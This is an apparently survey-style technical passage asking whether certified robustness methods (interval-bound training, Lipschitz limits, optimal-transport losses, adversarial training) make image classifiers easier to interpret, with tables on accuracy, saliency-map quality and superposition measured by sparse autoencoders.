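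This could be an advantage for interpretation, and it doesn't depend on neurons being stable. Networks with only non-negative weights never have opposing routes, so their tightness is always 1. This may partly explain why Chu and colleagues found such networks easier to interpret, though sparsity may have mattered more. Interval-bound training nearly eliminates cancellation without banning negative weights, but nobody seems to have tested whether people understand the resulting networks better.

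Training for tight bounds discourages cancellation, where the same pixel counts both for and against the same label through different paths in the network. Different pixels can still have opposite effects on a label. For example, ink in the middle of an image can count against the label 0 while ink around the edge counts for it.

Requiring interval bounds to be exact greatly restricts a network. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that, in their two-layer network, interval arithmetic is exact only if, for each input and output, all routes between them have the same sign. If there are d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs that indicate whether an input raises or lowers an output can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

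The reason is that any one hidden neuron determines all the signs. Every route from an input to an output must have the same sign as the product of that neuron's incoming weight from the input and its outgoing weight to the output. So any two labels must respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. The digits 3 and 8 don't fit this rule, because ink in the right-hand curves is evidence for both, while ink on the far left is evidence for an 8 and against a 3.

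Zero weights let a network avoid the restriction. If each hidden neuron copied a single input, only one route would connect any input to any output, and nothing could cancel. That layer would not be useful, but sparser layers in general leave fewer routes to conflict. Real ReLU networks have some zero weights, and their on-off patterns vary between images, so they can avoid part of the restriction. The theorem still shows which way interval-bound training pushes the weights.

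Cancellation is useful when one piece of evidence has to overrule another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 1 when two particular strokes are present and 0 when they are absent, and a neuron should respond only if there is exactly one of them. The formula

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

does this, because it gives 1 for one stroke and 0 for none or both. When both strokes are present, each input has a route of strength 1 and another of strength −2, so the tightness is only a third. A person can follow this small circuit easily, yet interval-bound training penalises it. Networks with tight interval bounds can in principle approximate any continuous function, but they may have to do so less directly.

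### Why so many neurons switch off

Training can shrink intervals more easily by turning neurons off than by rearranging signs. A ReLU whose input lies in [1, 3] passes on an interval of width 2, but one whose input lies in [−3, −1] always outputs 0, so it passes on no uncertainty. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is why interval-bound training, unlike the stability loss, favours neurons that are off.

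The pressure is probably greatest early in training. Shi and colleagues calculate that, with a common way of setting the initial weights, each layer multiplies the width of the intervals by ¼√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. This is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. They also found that more neurons ended up off when ε rose faster.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that most neurons in a CIFAR-10 network were dead after interval-bound training, while more than 95% were unstable in a normally trained network. A neuron counts as dead if its computed upper limit over the perturbation region around an image is zero or less, so a neuron that is dead around a picture of a ship may be active on a picture of a horse. A neuron counts as unstable if its computed limits allow it to be either active or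 inactive within that region. These limits can be wider than the neuron's true range, so some of the 95% may never actually switch.

The *CTBENCH* benchmark, for which Mao and colleagues retrained and compared the main certified training methods, avoids this problem by sampling. They ran 50 slightly changed versions of each image through a network and counted the neurons that switched. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many switching neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method, and both had far fewer than an ordinary network. Sampling can miss a switch, but for the certified networks the counts were close to the upper limits from interval arithmetic.

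They describe this as a less fragmented loss surface, with fewer linear pieces around each image. A person interpreting the network therefore gets a linear formula for an image that comes closer to holding across the whole region and involves fewer neurons, since more are off. Like the stability loss, this helps with only one image at a time.

### The price, and what newer methods give back

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, as the comparison in the first section showed, interval-bound training closes almost the whole gap between robustness in tests and provable robustness, and it costs very little accuracy. CIFAR-10 is much harder. With ε = 8/255, Mao and colleagues report the following results for the same architecture:

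| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| Interval bounds | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The adversarially trained network and the one trained with interval bounds are about equally robust under attack, but the second is 30 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. Making the robustness provable reduces accuracy by roughly that much here. Any gain in interpretability has to be weighed against this drop in accuracy, because a network that distinguishes fewer things should be easier to explain anyway.

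MTL-IBP, in the last row, trains on a weighted mixture of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. TAPS, another recent method, uses intervals in the first part of the network and an adversarial search in the rest. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP as ways to reduce the excessive constraint intervals place on a network. These methods' training losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds, so a stronger verifier has to provide the proofs after training.

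At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 78.82% test accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy, compared with 67.49% and 55.99% for plain interval bounds. The improvement seems to come from allowing cancellation again. In *CTBENCH*, at the smaller ε on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had lower tightness, and the best had tightness close to 0. A verifier that splits problems into cases can handle the cancellation, but a person tracing routes has the same difficulty as before. So at small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy have lost most of the advantage described above. At large ε, tightness stays much higher and the pattern is less clear.

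Some of the apparent progress came from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method for many balances between test accuracy and certified accuracy. Plain interval bounds did better than earlier papers had reported, particularly when training spent more time on the ordinary loss. At ε = 8/255, they were among the best methods when test accuracy was the priority. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the common practice of tuning on the test images had inflated published results.

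The *CTBENCH* comparisons of tightness and active neurons use one tuned version of each method. If training with plain interval bounds can produce quite different networks depending on the settings, some of the differences between methods may come from how much weight each version gives to provability rather than from the methods themselves.

Interval terms can also serve as a mild penalty when proofs aren't the main goal. De Palma and colleagues tested ForwAbs, a substitute for the interval loss that needs only one extra evaluation of the network. Adding it to a fast form of adversarial training made networks more robust and prevented a failure in which they resist weak attacks but break down under stronger ones. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) develops interval-based penalties for networks that stand in for a more complicated model. A mild penalty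 probably removes little of the cancellation, judging by IBP-R, whose tightness was 0.033 at the smaller ε.

### Selective neurons or lost capacity?

If only a few neurons respond to each image, the neurons may have become selective, each responding to something specific, which would make them easier to describe. Or training may have disabled most of them, leaving a smaller network to do the same job.

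Several results suggest that networks lose capacity under interval-bound training. Shi and colleagues, having already changed the normalisation and initial weights, added a penalty that keeps a balance between active and inactive neurons. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the penalty raised test accuracy from 45.4% to 46.7% and certified accuracy from 32.4% to 33.5%. Forcing more neurons to be active should not have helped if they had been inactive because they were usefully selective.

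Lyu and colleagues changed the neurons' activation function to one they call ParamRamp. It has a slight slope below zero, so that training can still adjust a neuron that is off. It also has a flat ceiling at an adjustable height, so that a neuron can ignore small changes while outputting something other than zero. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, their best version raised test accuracy from 60.8% to 65.8%, and the share of images that intervals could certify from 44.8% to 52.2%. The slope without the ceiling gave 67.7% test accuracy and certified 48.0% of images. Since the slope alone helped so much, many neurons had probably been stuck off because training could not adjust them.

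Gowal and colleagues looked at the weights that first-layer neurons apply to small patches of an image. After interval-bound training, these weights were extremely sparse, which they took as a sign that the method strongly limits a network's capacity. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training seemed to them to produce more meaningful patterns, although those were also sparser than in an ordinary network. They judged the patterns by eye, but few others in this field have looked at what neurons detect at all, and the comparison doesn't favour interval-bound training.

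In *CTBENCH*, by Mao and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST network has about 43% of its neurons on for a typical image. With ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than plain interval bounds did, yet had higher test accuracy and higher certified accuracy. With ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons on than plain interval bounds did, and again did better. So having fewer active neurons isn't harmful in itself, and the better methods may be switching off neurons that the task doesn't need. On CIFAR-10 with a large ε, none of the certified methods kept more neurons on.

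When Mao, Müller and colleagues doubled the width of a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds at ε = 2/255, test accuracy rose only from 67.93% to 68.06%. If a shortage of neurons were limiting accuracy, the gain should have been larger, unless most of the new neurons also died. The restrictions on the weights may matter more than the number of neurons, but this experiment doesn't settle the question either.

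The published counts are averages over images, so they can't be used to tell which of the two explanations is right. For example, two networks with 1,000 neurons each could both have 100 on for any given image. If one network always uses the same 100, the other 900 could be deleted, but if the second uses a separate 100 for each digit, all its neurons are useful. Both would score 10% on the *CTBENCH* measure and could have the same share of dead neurons by Lyu and colleagues' definition.

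A better test would start by counting how many test images activate each neuron. Neurons that never activate are lost capacity. For the rest, researchers could use a test like the one in *DUNE* to check whether each neuron has a single describable function. They could also disable each neuron and see whether accuracy falls mainly on the images that activate it.

The comparison would need an ordinary network with the same test accuracy, perhaps a smaller one. Otherwise, neurons trained with interval bounds might be easier to describe only because their network does less. Mao and colleagues have published the trained *CTBENCH* networks, so most of this test would need no new certified training.

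## Do Lipschitz limits make a network's explanations clearer?

Interval-bound training controls a network neuron by neuron. A Lipschitz limit instead caps how strongly the whole network can react to a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The distance ‖x − x′‖ is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

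Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with one score, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. If a photograph scores 0.3, any change to it smaller than 0.3 lowers the score by less than 0.3, so the answer is still "cat". The proof requires one run of the network and no splitting into cases. For networks with several labels, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified distance as the gap between the top two scores divided by L√2, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

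These distances aren't comparable with the ε of earlier sections, which limits the change to each pixel. A Euclidean distance of 0.3 could mean a change of 0.3 in one MNIST pixel or about 0.011 in each of the 784 pixels, whereas ε = 0.1 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8.

A large gap between scores guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network with a gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 can close it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is certified to keep its classification of the same image under any change of up to about 0.24.

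### Keeping the constant small

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants to get an upper bound. A ReLU layer's constant is at most 1, and a weight layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

This product can greatly overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron y = ReLU(1000x) that feeds a second neuron, ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but the output is always 0. They cite measurements on ordinary networks in which the product was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

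The usual remedy is to constrain every layer during training. Some methods add a penalty that pushes each layer towards an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Others compute the weights with a formula that only produces allowed matrices. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the product becomes a meaningful certificate once every layer is constrained. Many of these networks also replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values in small groups of neurons. Standard attention layers, which language models depend on, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of image classifiers. The evidence in this section therefore comes from image classifiers.

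Kuang and colleagues returned to the simple product, adding it to the training loss with a weight that rises whenever the product exceeds its target. They also replaced each ReLU with a cosine and a sine, whose combined slope always has length 1. On MNIST, they compared this method with four more elaborate ones at ten limits between 10 and 100. Theirs had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits, while CPL, one of the other methods, had the lowest at the three tightest. With ordinary ReLUs, the product penalty still narrowly beat the other four methods at the three loosest limits, but at the tightest limit its loss was six times that of the cosine-sine version. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so lower training loss made little difference on new images.

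The penalty can work because networks that compute the same function can have different products. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but can change the product. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an exact equivalent with an arbitrarily large product. Penalising the product discourages one layer from magnifying signals that the next layer shrinks, so the size of a weight should become a better guide to its effect. This could help someone reading the weights, much as less cancellation does in interval-bound training. But the cosines could make the network harder to read, because a cosine neuron gives the same output at many input levels. "Fires when there is a curve" describes a ReLU neuron more naturally than one whose output rises and falls repeatedly as the curve gets stronger. Kuang and colleagues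 did not test interpretability.

### A loss that gives the gradient a meaning

The best-developed claim that Lipschitz limits help explanations comes from Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They studied saliency maps made from the input gradient. In ordinary networks these maps often look like noise. They combined a Lipschitz limit of 1 with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For two classes A and B, the loss is

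(average score on B) − (average score on A) + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

where y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The first two terms push the classes' scores apart. Without a Lipschitz limit the scores could grow forever, but with a limit of 1 the difference between two images' scores can't exceed the distance between the images. The last term penalises any image whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least m, and λ sets its weight.

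Minimising this loss is equivalent to solving a transport problem that pairs images of one class with images of the other. In the ideal solution, the scores of two paired images differ by exactly the distance between them. Suppose image x is at (0, 0), its partner z is at (3, 4), and their scores are 2 and −3. The score has to fall by 5 over a distance of 5, and its slope can't exceed 1, so it must fall at a slope of 1 all the way along the straight line from x to z. The gradient at x therefore points directly away from z, and stepping against it leads to z.

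Serrurier and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that, if the two classes are far enough apart compared with m, the point

x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

lies exactly on the decision boundary. In the example this is (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of 2 from x. Since the score at x is 2, no closer point can change the answer, so the certificate is exact and the gradient points to the nearest image that would flip the decision. They therefore treat the gradient as a counterfactual explanation, meaning one that shows what would have to change for the answer to be different.

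The theorem applies to a perfect minimiser, which a trained network only approximates. The transport problem also measures distance in pixels, so every point on the line between an image and its partner is just a blend of the two. To produce visible changes in photographs of faces, such as adding a moustache, Serrurier and colleagues moved the image five to twenty times the distance the formula gives for reaching the boundary, so the network probably changes its answer well before a person would see a moustache. They also concede that the counterfactuals were less convincing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

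### How much clearer the maps were

Serrurier and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary ones with the same numbers of layers and neurons. To test fidelity, they replaced groups of pixels with random values and measured how well the map's total importance for each group correlated with the fall in the score. To test stability, they compared the maps of nearby inputs. The table gives both as correlations, so higher is better.

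| Images | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, transport loss | Stability, ordinary | Stability, transport loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA, moustache label) | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The maps improved on every dataset, although the gain in fidelity on cats and dogs was tiny. Even the maps with the highest fidelity in the table account for only about 6% of the variation in how far the score falls. The face networks also behaved quite differently. The transport-trained network found 86% of moustaches but also reported moustaches on 24% of faces without them, while the ordinary network found 47% and wrongly reported them on 1%.

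The study also compared saliency maps with ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that mattered for recognising the object. A score of 1 would mean that a map matches people's markings as well as different people's markings match each other.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 74.8% | 0.33 |
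| ResNet50, trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| ResNet50 design, transport loss | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger version, transport loss | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The transport-trained networks agreed with people more than any of the roughly 100 other networks in the comparison did, including one trained specifically for such agreement. Lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain this, since VGG16, an older network, had 71.3% accuracy and an agreement score of only 0.35.

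The scores alone don't show that Serrurier and colleagues' networks rely less on spurious clues, though the researchers take the result as a sign that they do. An ordinary network could use the same parts of the photograph as a person and still score badly because its gradient is noisy. Part of the improvement may therefore come from smoother maps rather than a change in what the network uses.

### The constraint or the loss?

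The transport-trained networks differed from the ordinary ones in their layers, activation function and loss. Serrurier and colleagues did not vary these separately when measuring explanations. Their only ablation compared the accuracy of networks trained with two versions of the transport loss.

Limiting spectral norms can't by itself make a network's explanations clearer. Dividing each layer's weights in a plain ReLU network by that layer's spectral norm, and rescaling the biases to match, gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so the decisions stay the same and the saliency maps change only in overall brightness. The limit matters only when the loss also requires a definite gap between scores, as the transport loss does through m. Serrurier and colleagues used orthogonal layers, a stricter constraint that rescaling alone can't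 satisfy.

The transport loss isn't strictly necessary either. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) found that 1-Lipschitz networks gave more consistent explanations than ordinary networks of similar accuracy. Serrurier and colleagues note that this study didn't use their loss. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis by one of Serrurier's co-authors, repeats the ImageNet result, but nobody seems to have replicated it independently.

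Robust networks also had gradients that look meaningful to people before anyone studied the transport loss for this purpose. Tsipras and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that after adversarial training, gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. Santurkar and colleagues (2019) then showed that following such a gradient could turn a picture into something resembling another class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same effect in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is a Lipschitz limit, because the noise level caps how quickly a rescaled version of the vote can change. So a Lipschitz limit can produce gradients that look meaningful to people without a transport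 loss.

The effect doesn't require strong robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues, in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), found it after mild adversarial training that barely reduced accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet50's score of 0.33 is therefore surprising, because it is no better than the ordinary network's. Gradients that look good to researchers may not match the regions that people mark as important.

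### Why gradients come to look like pictures

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns. A classifier has to react to some changes that turn one realistic image into another, but reacting to random noise doesn't help it classify. If training penalises the size of the gradient, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to stop reacting to noise. The gradient that remains consists mostly of realistic changes, so it looks like part of a picture.

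They tested this on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, smoothing and adversarial training. With all three methods, the gradients first looked more like pictures as training put more weight on robustness. Beyond a certain point, the networks also stopped reacting to useful changes in the input, and both their accuracy and the gradients' resemblance to pictures declined. Tightening a Lipschitz limit may therefore make explanations clearer only up to a point. The link also works in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) made networks more robust by training them directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people.

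A gradient that looks like a picture can still mislead. Srinivas and colleagues note that some explanation methods produce striking maps that don't depend on how the model behaves. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), most claims that robust networks match human vision rest on visualisations and have not been formally tested with human subjects. In one study that did ask people, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) penalised input gradients and found that people rated the resulting mistakes as more plausible than those of other defended models, as reported by Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. People might still be unable to predict these mistakes, even if they find them plausible.

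A better test uses images in which researchers know which pixels can matter. BlockMNIST places a digit beside a meaningless block. Serrurier and colleagues report that in an ordinary network, 42.5% of the 5% of pixels ranked most important fell in the block. The figure was below 1% for both an adversarially trained network and one trained with the transport loss. In this test, the gradients of robust networks do seem to point to the informative part of the image, but the transport loss had no advantage over adversarial training.

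### From pixels to neurons

*Sparks of Explainability* points out that saliency maps show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what the model detects there. The folded weights of a stable network have the same limit. The thesis describes a classifier of French railway signals that was over 90% accurate. For white signals, the maps often highlighted areas away from the lights, and nobody could tell from the maps what the classifier had detected there. A Lipschitz limit could make such maps sharper without making the neurons behind them easier to describe.

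Lipschitz limits may not make individual neurons easier to interpret, because rotating a layer's outputs preserves their length and so doesn't change the layer's spectral norm. Suppose two neurons copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the next layer copies them again. A person can easily label each neuron. Now rotate the first layer by 45°, so that its neurons compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and let the second layer rotate back. The final output is the same, but each first-layer neuron now mixes both inputs.

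| | Copy, then copy | Rotate, then rotate back |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 |
| Interval radius of each output, for inputs in [−1, 1] | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |

The Lipschitz bound does not steer training toward the readable version of the network. Interval bounds and ℓ1 penalties do, because they depend on which directions the neurons represent.

The argument is exact only when no activation function comes between the two layers. ReLU and GroupSort act on particular neurons or groups of neurons, so rotating the values before them usually changes what the network computes. Some neuron directions may then suit the task better than others, even though the spectral norm is the same after any rotation. GroupSort could also make neurons harder to label. If it sorts a curve detector and a fur detector as a pair, one output is always the larger value,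 so it can represent curves in one image and fur in another.

Some Lipschitz methods do depend on neuron directions. One, called AOL, rescales the weights leaving each neuron according to how much they overlap with the weights leaving the others. But the weights leaving different neurons in an orthogonal layer don't overlap, and any rotation of the layer satisfies AOL equally well. The copying and rotating layers in the example are both orthogonal, so even AOL doesn't make training favor one over the other.

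A spectral limit does force features to shrink when a network stores many of them in few neurons. Storing five features of length 1 as a pentagon in two dimensions requires a spectral norm of √2.5, or about 1.58. With a limit of 1, each feature has to shrink to a length of about 0.63, while two features at right angles could keep their full length. So a Lipschitz limit might reduce superposition without aligning the remaining features with individual neurons. The next section examines whether robust networks in general have less superposition.

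There is no direct evidence on whether Lipschitz limits make hidden neurons easier to interpret. Serrurier and colleagues generated images that strongly activate their ImageNet network's class outputs, and a goldfish and a butterfly were much easier to recognise in them than in the ordinary network's images. But class outputs are already labelled, so clearer images of them don't show that hidden neurons, which have no labels, have clearer meanings.

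Khan and colleagues avoid the problem by making only the final decision readable. Their network converts an image into a list of numbers, then chooses the class of the nearest stored prototype. On MNIST, adding a Lipschitz penalty kept accuracy at about 53% under a strong attack with ε = 0.2, while all the networks without the penalty essentially collapsed. They enforce the limit only by sampling, so they measured this robustness but did not prove it. A person can see which prototype was nearest, but would still have to study the hidden layers to find out why.

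## Does training for robustness untangle a network's features?

The pentagon example showed that a Lipschitz limit forces overlapping features to shrink, which suggests a wider link between robustness and superposition. If overlapping features make a network easy to fool, then training it to resist attacks should reduce the overlap and leave less for a person to untangle. The studies discussed here all test this with adversarial training, not certified training.

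### How small changes add up

The idea goes back to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Later studies use a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Each input x is a list of 100 numbers, one per feature, and most of them are usually zero. The network compresses the list into 20 numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Before the final ReLU, the output for feature i is

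(wᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature itself, the sum is interference, and the constant bᵢ is usually negative, so that the ReLU removes small amounts of interference.

At most 20 directions can be at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. If the network stores all 100 features as vectors of length 1 and spreads them as evenly as it can, a typical overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is about 0.2 in size. These overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and the overlaps partly cancel.

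An attacker can make the overlaps add up instead. Suppose the attacker can change the input by a total distance of 0.1. Without overlap, the attacker can move one output by at most 0.1. With overlap, the best attack changes the output's own feature by only 0.045 and each of the other 99 by about 0.009, choosing the sign of each change so that all the interference pushes the output the same way. This moves the output by about 0.22, and four-fifths of that comes from the unrelated features. In a deeper network, the next layer receives these errors as input, and the attacker can exploit overlap there too.

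Elhage and colleagues measured the effect by varying how rare the features were, since rarer features lead to more superposition. They limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. More data would not necessarily help, because even a model that fits unlimited data as well as possible can overlap its features. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks, and noted that adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

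### Adversarial training in the toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 models on features that ranged from always present to present 10% of the time, and again found that vulnerability rose with superposition. Vulnerability dipped when models arranged their features in opposite pairs, probably because each feature then interferes with only one other.

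Making features rarer or more common also changes the inputs, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained a second set of models on the same range of data, with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs. At a given rarity, the adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

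One informal explanation is that ordinary training keeps interference low on average, so a network can have feature overlaps that rarely matter, while adversarial training penalises the worst case, where many small overlaps combine.

Superposition is only partly reduced at this attack size. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training with a simpler attack, and superposition disappeared completely only when they allowed changes of 80% of the input's length.

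### Untangling or forgetting?

A network can reduce overlap between its features by rearranging them at wider angles or by storing fewer of them. Rearranging them would be better for a person studying the network, because it would make the network easier to interpret without losing any features.

The measure Gorton and Lewis use, features per dimension, can't detect whether features have been rearranged. It is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, divided by 20. It doesn't depend on the angles between them, so it can fall only if the network drops features or shortens them. The interference figure does depend on angles, but dropping features also lowers it. If a model stopped storing 30 of its 100 features and left the other 70 unchanged, about half of all pairs would lose their overlap, and the average would fall by about half.

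Gorton and Lewis also plotted how features overlapped in pairs of models trained on equally rare features. The robust models had less superposition, but the patterns looked very similar, which fits dropping features better than rearranging them. But the robust models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are harder to attack than others, so training for robustness may also rearrange features somewhat.

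*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues that adversarially trained models show less superposition because they drop features. Elimadi used the same toy model and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. At four levels of feature rarity, the adversarially trained model dropped more features than the ordinary one. Elimadi chose those levels because the difference was consistent there, so it may not hold at others.

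Elimadi ran a second experiment to test which features adversarial training removes. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed in 2019 that image classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. To imitate this, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of feature rarity. The ordinary model kept all 100 at the two levels where features were rarest, so adversarial training caused the loss.

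However, the choice of 6.0 and 0.2 nearly guarantees this result. When all the features are equally rare, the 70 small ones together account for only about 0.3% of the average squared size of an input, so a model loses almost nothing by ignoring them. The attack can also be much larger than these features. When features are present 10% of the time, a typical input has a length of about 10, so the attacker can change it by about 1, which is five times the largest value a small feature can take. The experiment shows that adversarial training drops features that are very weak compared with the attack, but not that it can distinguish fragile features from reliable ones of similar strength, which is the harder problem in real images.

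Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones the model kept. This is less certain, because the printed formula for interference, WWᵀ, compares the 20 hidden dimensions with each other, while comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. The formula may just be a misprint, since the written description refers to features. But Elimadi also rescaled the directions before comparing them, and the direction of a feature with almost no length may mostly be a leftover from training. Neither problem affects the counts of dropped features, which depend only on lengths.

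Losing features could still make a network easier for people to understand. With 30 features left in 20 dimensions, the model stores 1.5 per dimension instead of 5, and people have 70 fewer to explain. If the lost features in a real classifier were patterns that people can't see, the network would become less accurate but easier to understand. The toy features are positions in a list, though, so they can't show whether training removes the features that people find hard to recognise. Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes real networks more interpretable.

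The toy model also can't show whether individual neurons get clearer. Its hidden layer has no ReLU, so nothing ties features to particular neurons, as with the copying layers in the previous section. Elhage and colleagues found that features started to line up with neurons once they added a ReLU to the hidden layer. Common features then had their own neurons, while rarer ones shared neurons. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Elimadi used that version for their adversarial training.

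### ImageNet classifiers that are easier to decompose

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers can't count them. Gorton and Lewis used SAEs as a substitute. They took ResNet-18 image classifiers that another group had trained on ImageNet, one trained without attacks and the others trained against attacks of increasing size. For each classifier, they trained SAEs to rebuild a layer's activations from only 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. The more robust the classifier was, the more accurately the SAEs rebuilt its activations.

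Gorton and Lewis reason that an SAE should do worse when there is more superposition, because it has more features to keep apart. They say they can think of no other change in a network that would lower the error. But the error could also fall if a robust network's activations vary less. If all of a layer's activations lay close to a single line, an SAE could reconstruct them with one feature, however many features the network represented along that line. The work on gradients in the previous section suggests that robust networks stop reacting to noise, which could make their activations simpler without separating the remaining features. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations first, which removes differences in overall scale but not in how simple the activations are.

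They also counted the SAE features active on normal and attacked images. In the deepest part of the network, the average rose from 126 on normal images to 351 under a strong, many-step attack, as would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But a weaker one-step attack raised that average only to 128, and in the first layer even the strong attack raised the count only from 36 to 40.

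The better reconstruction is useful for interpreting a network, whatever caused it, because 16 active features capture more of what a robust network is doing. Gorton and Lewis did not test whether those features were easier to name.

### Some robust networks have more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They train an SAE on a layer and work out each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

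F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and three others have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and anything above 1 means features must share neurons. In toy models where the true amount of superposition was known, this measure correlated with it at 0.94. The absolute numbers depend on the SAE's size, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

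They then trained classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 against attacks of several strengths. They also varied the number of classes and the size of the network.

| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | up to twice as many |
| Three classes | more after mild training, fewer after strong training |
| Ten classes | up to 60% fewer, mostly in early layers |
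| One hidden layer of 8 neurons | fewer, for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | more, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | up to four times as many |

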